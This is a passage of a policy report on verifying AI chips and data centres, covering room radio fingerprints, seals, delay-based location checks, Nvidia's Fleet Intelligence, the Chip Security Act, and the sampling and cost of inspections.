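*Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a 6 m steel container holding empty metal drums. This version lets an inspector check a room remotely without trusting the owner's measuring equipment. It was mainly intended for stored nuclear warheads, but the paper names data centres as another possible use.

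The equipment includes 20 small aluminium mirrors on motors. Each mirror has 200 positions, so there are about 10⁴⁶ combinations, each with its own fingerprint. On the first visit, the inspector installs the equipment and the room is sealed. The inspector then secretly records the fingerprints for a random selection of combinations. Later, the inspector sends the owner one of those combinations, and the owner has to set the mirrors to it and return the measurement within a short time. If the room has changed, the measurement should not match the recorded fingerprint. The inspector uses each combination only once, and can hide the recorded combinations among others whose fingerprints nobody knows.

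A measurement takes about 0.4 seconds, so the inspector could record 43,200 combinations in about five hours. That is enough for one real question a minute for 30 days.

Moving one drum by about 1 mm changed the fingerprint by more than three standard deviations above its average variation over four weeks of measurements. Moving it by 7.5 mm had as much effect as removing it. Tobisch and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. If the ordinary variation followed a normal distribution, about one answer in 740 would exceed the three-standard-deviation threshold even when nothing had moved, or about two false alarms a day at one question a minute.

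The owner might instead train software to predict the answers. The best neural network failed when trained on about a million measurements, but Tobisch and colleagues extrapolate that 11 million would be enough. Collecting that many would take about eight weeks of continuous measuring, and the inspector would have to add mirrors or renew the secret list before then.

A working data hall is much harder to monitor than a sealed container indoors. People walk through it, doors open and cables sway in the airflow. Heat also makes the racks expand. A 2 m steel rack grows by about 0.24 mm when it warms by 10 °C, and a hall has more than a hundred racks. Fans disturb a room-sized system less because the metal server cases shield them, but this shielding also means the system would detect little of what happens inside a server.

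Room fingerprints therefore seem best suited to places that nobody needs to enter, such as a store of spare accelerators. Fingerprints of individual servers would suit the hall better. Either kind could conflict with MIRI's design for pod enclosures, which includes transmitters that fill the enclosure with radio noise. The two systems would have to take turns or use different frequencies.

### Keeping a verified state between visits

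Nuclear inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record that something they verified has not changed. Without it, they have to measure everything again. In a data centre, seals, cameras and access logs would provide that record, and radio fingerprints might add to it.

A seal shows that someone has opened a door, moved a plug or removed a cover. To make seals hard to copy, MIRI suggests transparent resin with reflective particles, whose random arrangement the inspector records beforehand. Seals protect a component only once they are applied, so they can't show whether it was altered during manufacture. A broken seal also doesn't show what was done after it was broken.

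A camera with a clear view can fill that gap, and an access log shows who was there. Each kind of record can partly make up for the weaknesses of another. The owner could alter the log to hide a visit, but the visit might still appear on camera. A serial number inside the server can show which module a technician removed, which the camera may not capture.

Technicians would have to break some seals to make routine repairs. At the rate of interruptions that Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a cluster of 5,000 H100s would have between two and three interruptions a day. If one in five required opening a server, technicians would break about three seals a week. For each repair, the technician could work in view of a camera, keep the failed part for inspection, and record the identity of its replacement, perhaps with a fingerprint of the chip.

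After a repair, somebody has to apply a new seal and record a new radio fingerprint. If the owner does this alone, an unauthorised change could become part of the new reference. The inspectors therefore need somebody on site, or at least a prompt visit after each repair. Staat and colleagues see a similar risk in gradually updating a fingerprint to account for ageing, and recommend studying what attacks this would allow.

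Cankaya goes further, treating physical monitoring of the equipment as necessary for the foreseeable future. His design includes seals, cameras and hardware fingerprints as useful layers, but he doubts that they can give full assurance against a state whose abilities the inspector doesn't fully know. Such a state could build a copy of the whole arrangement, practise on it in secret and then use only the methods that worked. He thinks several imperfect layers can still deter cheating, because the state would have to get past all of them at once without being detected.

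He also wants guards and access controls because his design depends on nobody moving a cable or replacing a splitter. Rival states can't be confident that a complex chip made by the other side contains nothing hidden, so each side uses its own devices and the two compare results. The comparison is valid only if the devices receive the signals they are supposed to receive.

Cankaya proposes continuous monitoring of the site's perimeter, the people who enter, the devices they touch and the cabling of the monitoring equipment. Inspectors would check seals and individual components only occasionally, at random. His paper is a working draft that invites criticism, and it reports no trial of the complete system. The argument for guards is still persuasive, because the experiments with radio fingerprints tested selected disturbances, not a well-funded opponent with time to prepare.

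Guards also add to the cost. MIRI estimates that the materials for enclosing and monitoring eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, at most about 0.5% of the price of the racks, and expects guarding and inspection to make up more of the total cost. Guards are also a security risk for the owner, since a guard who can watch every cable can learn a lot about the site. Cankaya suggests using teams of guards from diverse backgrounds who watch one another.

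Even with guards, a broken seal or an unexpected reading may have an innocent cause. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if the parties treated every fault as a violation, but that a cheater would benefit if they excused every incident. He wants them to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, to follow until they can decide whether an incident was a fault or a violation.

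## What can a chip's own signals say about where it is?

Between visits, an inspector can check the location of an accelerator that is running and connected to a network by sending it a message from a server at a known position and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the accelerator is near the server. This method, called delay-based location verification, is the basis of the timed signals that the Chip Security Act would accept.

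*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compares ways to locate a chip. Satellite navigation can be accurate to about 3 m, but according to the report, the signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and someone could fake them for about $200. Phone masts and wifi routers can place a device to within 50 to 500 m, but an accelerator would typically need an added antenna, and the infrastructure is insecure. Delay-based methods are much less precise, at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, but they are harder to spoof and probably need no new hardware.

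### How a timed reply limits the distance

1. A trusted server sends the accelerator a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The accelerator signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance, which defines a circle on the map.
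5. Other servers repeat the exchange, and the accelerator must be where all the circles overlap.

The signature and the timing are useful only together. A signature is equally valid from anywhere in the world, so attestation alone is no evidence of location. Without a signature, a fast reply could come from any machine near the server.

The maximum distance d is:

d = v × (t − p) / 2

Here t is the round-trip time, p is the time the accelerator takes to produce the signature, and v is the signal's speed. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. In a round trip of 1 ms it covers 200 km, so the accelerator is at most 100 km away. If signing takes 0.2 ms of that, the limit falls to 80 km.

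The inspector can safely subtract only the shortest time in which the owner could produce a signature, because subtracting more could make the circle too small to include the accelerator. If signing time varies unpredictably between 20 and 25 ms, the inspector can subtract only 20 ms, and the other 5 ms can add up to 500 km to the circle's radius. One remedy is to time a much simpler operation on a secret that the server and accelerator already share, and have the accelerator sign a record of the exchange afterwards.

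The limit also depends on the type of connection. Radio links and hollow-core fibres carry signals at almost 300,000 km/s. If the owner might have such a link, a 1 ms round trip proves only that the accelerator is within 150 km.

Suppose two servers are 150 km apart and each gets a reply from a chip quickly enough to show that the chip is within 100 km. The chip must then be where the two 100 km circles overlap, an area 50 km wide and about 130 km long. More servers can shrink this area, but not to the size of a room. Two rooms 20 m apart differ by only 0.2 microseconds in round-trip time, and a cable that takes a longer route through the building could easily hide that difference.

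### Why a slow reply proves little

A reply can be slow because the accelerator is far away, the network is congested, the cable takes a detour or the owner has deliberately delayed it. Any delay enlarges the circle in which the accelerator could be. An owner can therefore make an accelerator seem farther away than it is, but not closer, as long as only the genuine accelerator can sign the reply. Forwarding the question to an accelerator in another country doesn't hide the distance, because the signal still has to travel there and back.

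Some methods estimate distance from typical network delays instead of calculating a strict maximum from the speed of light. These estimates can be more precise, but they're easier to manipulate. IAPS gives the example of dark fibre, a private line without the congestion and indirect routing of the public internet. A reply over such a line arrives sooner than is typical, so the accelerator seems closer than it is. The strict maximum would still be correct.

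The method works best when the forbidden country is far away. For example, an accelerator in Johor, Malaysia, might answer a server in neighbouring Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so any reply within 13 ms rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, even over the fastest kind of link. A reply from Johor should take only a few milliseconds, which leaves a comfortable margin.

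Location is much harder to verify in South Korea. A server in Seoul is about 38 km from the North Korean border, so ruling out North Korea would require a chip to reply within about 0.25 ms. A chip in Busan, about 325 km from Seoul, could not reply that fast. Ruling out only China would require a reply within about 2.6 ms, or 3.9 ms if the connection is known to be ordinary fibre.

Actual networks are slower still. In June 2024, the typical round trip between Microsoft's data centres in Seoul and Busan took about 10 ms, according to the company's figures. In that time, a signal in fibre could travel about 1,000 km and back, far enough to reach Beijing from Seoul. A rule that treated a chip as smuggled whenever its response time couldn't rule out China would therefore flag compliant chips in Busan.

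Repeating the test helps if the delay comes from brief congestion, because the inspector needs only one fast reply. If one reply in five is fast enough, the chance that 30 independent attempts all fail is about 0.1%, which would still leave around 120 unexplained failures among 100,000 accelerators. Repetition does not help if the cable always takes a long route. The Korean figure probably reflects such a route, since it is a median over a month. A trusted server in Busan, which is more than 300 km from North Korea, would work better.

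Another suggestion is to compare the delay of the signed reply with that of an ordinary network ping to the same address. Congestion should slow both about equally, so a large extra delay in the signed reply could mean that the accelerator is somewhere behind that address. But the owner usually controls the machine that answers the ping and could delay the ping reply too. The comparison may help explain a false alarm, but it can't replace the strict distance limit.

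IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The estimate covers checking that chips are not in a restricted country, which IAPS considers much easier than locating a chip anywhere in the world. The figure looks plausible for software and a modest number of servers, but visiting chips that fail the check could easily cost more. IAPS also warns that it is difficult to choose where to put the servers and that the system would need to be updated as networks change.

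### What Nvidia has built and now requires

Nvidia introduced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that customers install an open-source program on their servers. The program reads data about the accelerators and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. It works with the Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but has built-in cryptographic attestation only for the last two.

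Most of the data concerns the equipment's condition. Operators can see how busy the accelerators are, how hot they get, how much power they use and which parts are failing. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the tool also groups accelerators by site and checks that servers use the same software and settings.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia's location software uses network delays and data from the accelerators to estimate where the accelerators are. According to a December 2025 Reuters report, cited in Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), the time a chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers can be used to estimate which country it is in. Country-level precision is about what we would expect from the calculations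 above.

The tool was voluntary at first, and Jacobs judged it unlikely to do much against smuggling because an operator could decline to install it. By early November 2026, according to Bloomberg, Nvidia had begun requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States.

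Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre accelerators. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist, though this estimate includes other makers' chips. The November announcement will increase the number covered, but it does not apply to manufacturers or universities that buy accelerators for their own use.

The tool is meant for government audits, so the Bureau of Industry and Security would see the evidence during an audit, not continuously. It is less clear how much Nvidia sees. Jacobs writes that Nvidia can tell when its chips appear in a forbidden region, while Tom's Hardware says it does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Both could be true if the data sits on Nvidia's servers but customers control access to it.

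According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia has not said how it will verify location during audits or when the requirement will take effect. The method matters because if the program obtains a signed report from the accelerator and measures the network delay separately, the delay shows only where the program is running. The report and the delay measurement must be part of the same exchange to give evidence about the accelerator's location. For an H100 without built-in attestation in the tool, the inspector would need another way to tie the reply to the hardware.

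Nvidia has also disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty for companies that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Companies that want more accelerators still have a reason to comply, but a front company that has already resold its servers does not. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval.

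### The Chip Security Act

A legal requirement could cover chip owners that Nvidia's sales conditions do not. Eight representatives introduced the House bill, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), in May 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland reported that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the defence bill, which had still not passed in early December.

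Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the committee's version of the bill for giving the Commerce Department too much time. It sets a one-year deadline for the first mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original bill. A separate study of stronger mechanisms could take two years, and the department would have up to two more years to require them. Rehman, who has no legal background, says better security could therefore take four years, and the quoted deadlines support this.

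The committee's text would also require a report to the Bureau whenever a mechanism "fail[s] to confirm" that a product has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. This standard suits checks based on reply times, since a slow reply leaves the location unconfirmed without proving a violation. But the Bureau would receive reports about network faults as well as smuggling. Allowing time for repairs would filter out some of the faults and also delay reports of real diversions.

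The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that it might not be. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

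Foster's account is second-hand and he supports the bill, but Nvidia's own software makes it believable. It is clearly feasible to estimate which country a cooperative customer's accelerator is in. None of these statements shows whether the system would work against an owner who is trying to deceive it. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected the bill's cost to companies to stay below the threshold that federal law sets for private-sector mandates. However, CBO (2026) considered mechanisms ranging from legal attestations to location trackers, so its estimate does not show what a timing system would cost.

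### The objection about back doors

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, an accelerator made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone control them remotely.

Nvidia soon made a similar argument to Americans who wanted exported chips to have a remote off switch. It wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). When Nvidia introduced its monitoring software, it again said that its accelerators had no remote shut-off or built-in physical tracker, and that customers installed the software themselves.

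A location check doesn't need a back door, because the accelerator only has to sign a random number and the owner can block the request at the network's edge. IAPS describes its proposal as a way for owners to make verifiable claims, not as a way to monitor them without their cooperation. The program that Nvidia's customers install is open source, so anyone can inspect it. These points are a good reply to the claim that location checks inherently give outsiders control.

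Open-source software on the server does not fully address the concerns of a government that distrusts the manufacturer, because it reveals nothing about the design of the silicon or the code that runs inside the accelerator. The location check could also become part of a remote off switch if it were combined with "region locking", which IAPS discusses. Under region locking, an accelerator stops working or slows down if nobody can verify its location.

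Under a treaty, if China wanted to verify accelerators in the United States, it would have to rely on certificates from Nvidia, an American company that could in principle certify a key for a device that isn't an accelerator. The parties would need independent evidence that each key belongs to a genuine chip, and servers that both sides trust.

### Silent chips and copied keys

An accelerator in a sealed crate or a switched-off server cannot reply, which looks the same as a broken network connection or a refusal to take part. IAPS suggests treating a missing reply as a reason to investigate, especially if the accelerator used to reply. A register of the accelerators that should be replying makes this much more useful, though it doesn't show where the silent ones are.

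Someone who extracts an accelerator's secret key can put it in another device near the trusted server. That device will reply quickly with a valid signature, even if the accelerator is thousands of kilometres away, and better timing cannot reveal the copy. The servers' records might expose it if both devices used the key at once, for example if one replied to a server in Singapore within 1 ms while the other replied to a server in Frankfurt within 1 ms, but not if the original accelerator never answered.

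A hardware fingerprint could make a copied key less useful, but the test would have to be fast or have a very predictable running time. Tee and Happel's program takes about 2.9 seconds. A 20 ms variation in that time would hide the extra travel time to an accelerator 2,000 km away.

IAPS expects delay-based checks to deter most cheats but accepts that moderately or highly capable ones could still manipulate the checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that such mechanisms need to reveal tampering, as in nuclear inspections, but don't need to be completely tamper-proof. That standard makes more sense for a key inside a server that inspectors can visit than for one they can only contact over a network, because they would not see a broken seal or an opened chip remotely.

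### Why a network address is weaker evidence

People can easily confuse a chip's network connection with its physical location. In October 2026, B300 accelerators were found on Chinese network addresses. The B300 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which is more advanced than the H200, the best Nvidia accelerator that Washington had allowed into China. The addresses are therefore a good reason to suspect smuggling, but they don't prove that the accelerators are in China.

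Routers use a network address to deliver data, and address databases usually link that address to a country using registration records and other clues. But accelerators abroad can appear to be in China, because a Chinese company can use addresses registered in China at a foreign data centre, or a machine in China can pass traffic to accelerators in another country. The second arrangement could be remote rental, which the new American licence rule did not yet cover in October. Smuggled accelerators in China could also appear to be abroad if they communicate through an address in Singapore.

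Timing can help separate these cases. If a server in Shanghai received a reply signed by the accelerator within 2 ms, the accelerator would have to be within 300 km, even over the fastest link, and so in mainland China or the sea nearby. Without the signature, the same reply would locate only the machine that answers at that address. The accelerators could still be elsewhere, and an owner who has smuggled them would have no reason to sign.

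### What a visit can settle

| Situation | Signed, timed reply | Physical visit |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator is in a different room from the one declared | Can't tell | Can establish the room |
| It is in storage or switched off | No reply | Can find it and switch it on |
| Another device has a copy of its key | May pass the check | A test of the hardware can expose a substitute |
| The owner refuses to take part | No evidence of location | No help unless the owner must admit inspectors |
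| Smugglers have taken it to an unknown place | Silence may raise suspicion | No help until someone finds the place |
| It moves after a successful check | The next check may reveal the move | Can't tell until the next visit |

A visit closes the first three gaps only if the inspector tests the hardware, since a count alone would not expose dummy servers.

Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring random or short-notice ones, so an owner would have time to move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive. An owner with advance warning could also bring missing accelerators back for the count. Timed checks at random moments between visits would make that harder, because each accelerator would have to be running near the declared site on days the owner couldn't predict.

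## How much inspection is enough, and what does it cost?

Testing servers takes much longer than counting them. Suppose a declared site has 12,500 eight-accelerator servers, and two inspectors need half an hour to query one and run a timed workload on it. Testing them all would take the pair about three years of working days, so they would test a random sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. An "altered" server is any that differs from the declaration, whether it is a dummy, a weaker model or a genuine machine with something added.

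### How many servers to test

Let p be the share of servers that are altered, and s the probability that the test catches an altered server. A server drawn at random then has a probability sp of exposing the cheating, and a probability 1 − sp of not doing so. If the draws are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − sp)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one altered server is therefore:

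P = 1 − (1 − sp)ⁿ

MIRI uses the same rule for tests that never miss (s = 1). If 1% of the 12,500 servers are altered (125 servers with 1,000 accelerators), inspectors using a perfect test need 299 draws to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered server. If the test catches only half of the altered servers inspected, they need 598 draws for the same chance.

The 95% means that if 1% of the servers were altered, an inspection like this would find at least one of them 95% of the time. It is not the probability that a site which passes is clean. If a smaller share were altered, the inspection could easily miss them all.

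The formula doesn't include the total number of servers, so a site ten times larger with the same 1% share of altered servers also needs 299 perfect tests. But the relevant quantity for a treaty or export rule is usually a number of accelerators, not a share. The table covers the example site with progressively fewer altered servers. Its last two rows account for inspectors not testing the same server twice, which matters when only a few servers are altered.

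| Altered servers | Accelerators in them | Chance that 299 perfect tests find one | Perfect tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1,000 | 95% | 299 |
| 94 (the American export threshold) | 752 | 90% | 397 |
| 10 | 80 | 21% | About 3,200 |
| 2 (the limit in one draft treaty) | 16 | 5% | About 9,700 |

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that enforcement gets more expensive as the computing power needed for a violation falls, because more actors can then break the rules. Sampling adds to that expense even at a single site, because inspectors would have to test more than three quarters of the servers in a hall to reliably detect tampering with two of them.

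A low chance of detection may still deter cheating. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which plans inspections of satellites, argues that inspections work partly by exposing violators to the risk of discovery, as well as by providing assurance. If ten altered servers stayed in place through four visits, each with a fresh sample of 299, the risk of discovery would rise from 21% after one visit to about 62% after four. A company might not accept that risk for 80 accelerators.

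A detection probability of s = 0.5 can mean two different things. The test might have an independent 50% chance of catching each altered server, in which case 598 draws give a 95% chance of detection. Or there might be a 50% chance that the test can't detect this kind of alteration at all, as with the logic cells that look identical under a microscope. In that case, 598 draws give about a 50% chance of detection, and a larger sample wouldn't help, although a different test might.

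The value of s also depends on how much of each server the inspectors examine. If the owner has altered one accelerator in each of 125 servers and the inspectors examine only one of the eight accelerators in each server they open, s can't exceed one eighth. They would then need to open 2,396 servers instead of 299.

### Why the draw has to be random

The formula fails if the owner can influence which servers the inspectors test. An owner who knows the sample in advance can make sure every server in it is genuine, so P falls to zero however many servers the inspectors test. If the inspectors choose a convenient row near the door, the altered servers may be at the other end of the hall.

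In a safer procedure, the owner first hands over a complete list of serial numbers and positions. The parties draw the sample only after that, using a random number that neither side controls. For example, each side can write down a number in secret, and the sum of the two determines the draw. Inspectors can test extra servers that look suspicious, but those don't count towards n.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes ways an owner could get around a fair draw of chips to inspect. Someone could move undeclared chips to another room during the visit, so inspectors would have to watch the exits. A storage site could claim that it had just shipped the chips the inspectors asked to see. A minimum holding period between receiving and shipping chips would make this excuse easy to check.

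The identity of the people who guide the inspectors also matters. According to Avellar, the indictment in the Super Micro case alleges that a defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. She recommends giving inspectors the names and credentials of all company representatives beforehand so they can check them on arrival.

### What false alarms do to the result

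If the test wrongly flags 1% of compliant servers, inspecting a sample of 598 at a compliant site would produce about six false alarms. Fewer than one compliant site in 300 would have none, so a rule that treated any alarm as a violation would wrongly accuse almost every compliant site.

The inspectors have to examine each flagged server with a better test, because the number of alarms alone doesn't reliably show whether a site is compliant. At a site where 1% of the servers are altered and s = 0.5, the same sample would raise about three real alarms and six false ones. A compliant site would raise nine or more about 15% of the time, so nine alarms are only weak evidence that any servers were altered.

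If that follow-up wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms, a compliant site will have an unexplained server in only about one visit in 17. This assumes that the two tests make mistakes for different reasons. If both compare the server with a reference that has memory from another supplier, both may flag the same genuine server. The follow-up can also dismiss real violations. If it confirms 90% of the altered servers that the quick test flagged, s falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and the inspectors need 665 draws instead of 598.

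### Turning the sample into hours and dollars

A site visit could combine a quick test of many servers, CT scans of some and destructive study of a few. Staff costs are the easiest to estimate. Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 Uppsala University study by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. That is roughly $60 an hour, or $120 when doubled to cover travel and overheads.

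The other inputs are assumptions for illustration:

- An accelerator costs $30,000 to replace and earns $2 an hour in rent.
- Technicians damage 1% of the accelerators that they remove and refit.
- A CT machine costs $50 an hour to run, and an electron microscope $200.
- A quick test takes two people half an hour and puts the server out of service for an hour.
- For CT, technicians remove all eight accelerators and scan each for an hour. This takes 12 hours of staff time per server and puts it out of service for a day.
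- For destructive study, a laboratory dismantles one accelerator from each server and images 1 mm² of its circuitry, which takes 36 hours of microscope time and 100 hours of staff time. The server is out of service for a day.

| | Quick test | CT scan | Destructive study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 598 | 60 | 5 |
| Instrument time | 299 hours | 480 hours | 180 hours |
| Staff time | 598 hours | 720 hours | 500 hours |
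| Staff cost | $72,000 | $86,000 | $60,000 |
| Instrument cost | Negligible | $24,000 | $36,000 |
| Lost rent | $10,000 | $23,000 | $2,000 |
| Hardware lost | None | $144,000 | $150,000 |
| Total, rounded | $80,000 | $280,000 | $250,000 |
| Chance of meeting an altered server if 1% are altered | 99.8% | 45% | 5% |

The last row shows the chance that the sample includes at least one altered server. Even a perfect test could not have a higher chance of detecting an alteration. A quick test would probably expose a dummy or a weaker model, but would miss an extra component in a genuine server. CT might find that component, but only if the 60 sampled servers include an altered one. Scanning 299 servers would raise the chance of including one to 95% and the cost of the CT work to about $1.4 million. The five destructive studies make sense only as a check on changes to a whole production run.

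The complete visit would cost about $610,000, or 0.02% of the $3 billion it would cost to replace the site's accelerators. Lost hardware makes up nearly half of the visit's cost, so doubling the price of an accelerator would raise that cost by nearly half, while doubling the rent would raise it by about 6%.

The cost estimate above depends most on the assumption that the rest of the site keeps working. Servers in a large training run depend on one another, so removing one may interrupt many. To roughly estimate the disruption, Baker supposes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. If every quick test did this, the lost rent would be about $2.9 million, almost five times the cost of the whole visit above. The owner can avoid most of this loss by moving work to spare servers before the test, but needs some notice to do so, which makes the test slightly less of a surprise.

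Destructive study is much more expensive with newer hardware. MIRI assumes a Blackwell rack costs $4 million and considers tearing down ten, which would cost tens of millions of dollars. By the sampling formula, if 1% of racks are altered, a sample of ten has only a 10% chance of including an altered one. The chance would reach 95% only if about a quarter of all the racks were altered.

### Sending the chips to the inspector

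Avellar suggests saving travel costs by having owners send their chips in for inspection. The US Bureau of Industry and Security would pick random serial numbers from a register and require the owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check them for swapped labels and replicas, then send them back. The Bureau could lend the owner a spare chip, and a missing or late chip would prompt an investigation. Each office would need secure storage and trained staff, so the scheme could start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

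The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. On its own it is fairly weak evidence, because a parcel can fly between most Asian cities within a day. Avellar therefore suggests requiring an established carrier such as DHL or FedEx, whose records would show where the parcel started.

She expects little disruption because data centres already replace faulty accelerators, and she thinks the random requests would add only a small fraction to this work. That fraction depends on the size of the fleet. At an American supercomputing centre, technicians replaced about 0.45% of a fleet of 1,056 accelerators a year. At that rate, the example site, with 100,000 accelerators, would replace about 450 a year, so 299 requests would add about two thirds to the work. Across a region with a million accelerators, the same number of requests would add about 7%.

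### The cost of sampling worldwide

Baker applied a similar formula to the whole world, assuming 2.5 billion chips, far more than existed, and a violation that needed 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting the violation. For comparison, Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year in nuclear inventories and verify 25,000 seals.

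The task looks much easier with current numbers. Epoch AI estimates that 20.2 million frontier chips exist. If a violation needed 10,000 of them, inspectors would have to examine only about 4,650 a year. If the violation took three months instead of a year, they would need a sample of that size every quarter, and in either case sampling works only for chips on a register.

Baker also estimated the cost of interruptions at 0.006% of the world's economic output, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections, and warned that these calculations are very rough. Still, they suggest that the cost of inspecting declared chips is unlikely to prevent an agreement. A shortage of qualified people could be a bigger problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes physical inspection as deployable today but labour-intensive. It also cites a four-level scheme for AI audits. The top level includes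 short-notice visits and destructive tests of hardware samples, and the scheme's designers call it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

### What inspectors are allowed to see

The dollar totals leave out the value of what inspectors learn. An inspector walking through a data hall may see how a company arranges its clusters or who its customers are, and an X-ray image may show how a chip designer solved a problem. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that human inspectors remember what they see, whereas software can discard everything except the agreed result. An owner who fears this exposure will restrict access, which lowers s or excludes servers from the draw.

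Managed access is the usual compromise. The owner may cover equipment, turn off screens and choose the route, as long as the inspectors can still answer the agreed question. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had a strict version. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that the inspectors could weigh and scan the vehicles but not enter them or the factory. This draft AI treaty would similarly give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated checks there.

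A gate check would suit a data centre whose owner refuses repeated visits to the hall. After one full count, inspectors could X-ray every crate that leaves and look for the dense blocks of server heat sinks. The scans would help keep the count up to date without showing inspectors the cables or the work on the machines, but they wouldn't reveal changes made inside the hall.

If managed access keeps inspectors out of part of the site, the sampling result doesn't apply to that part. An owner allowed to exclude 5% of the servers from the sample could put every altered server in that 5%. The parties would need another way to check those servers, such as an instrument that hides the details from the inspector.

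### Instruments that hide what they measure

An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret but displays only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. The idea comes from nuclear disarmament, where inspectors want to know whether an object is a real warhead and its owner wants to hide the design. The owner must be sure that the equipment leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that it doesn't pass everything. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) argues that this makes inspection systems more complex and harder for both sides to certify.

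Digital instruments for verifying warheads pose a similar inspection problem to AI chips because they contain chips too. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) say current inspection methods can't rule out hidden circuits among millions of transistors. They therefore built their barrier from about 500 simple electronic parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of these parts ever carry the sensitive signal.

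The instrument sends neutrons through an object and times their arrival. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies, and slower neutrons arrive later, so the size of the dip at a particular time shows how much uranium-235 the object contains. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in two agreed time windows, one at the dip and one away from it, and displays the totals with a row of lights. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a depleted-uranium fake, a difference of six standard deviations. Kowitt and colleagues haven't yet tested the circuit against fakes with the wrong shape.

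They also adopt a sampling rule for the inspection equipment. The inspecting side supplies n copies of the instrument, and the owner destroys and examines all but two, chosen at random. If two copies contain something malicious, the chance that both survive is 2 / [n(n − 1)], or about 2% with ten copies. A single malicious copy among ten would survive 20% of the time, so the owner would also need to compare the two survivors.

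### Comparing two objects without measuring either

The ratio measured from an unknown object means little unless it can be compared with the ratio from a genuine one. Template verification, another nuclear method, compares each object with a reference that both sides accept. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), inspectors and owners choose a deployed weapon at random as the reference, then keep it under joint custody. A state is unlikely to put fake warheads on its own missiles, so the weapon's deployment is evidence that it is real. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) stresses that every measurement of this kind is only as reliable as its reference.

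*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) presents a way to make the comparison without recording the secret. It borrows an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else.

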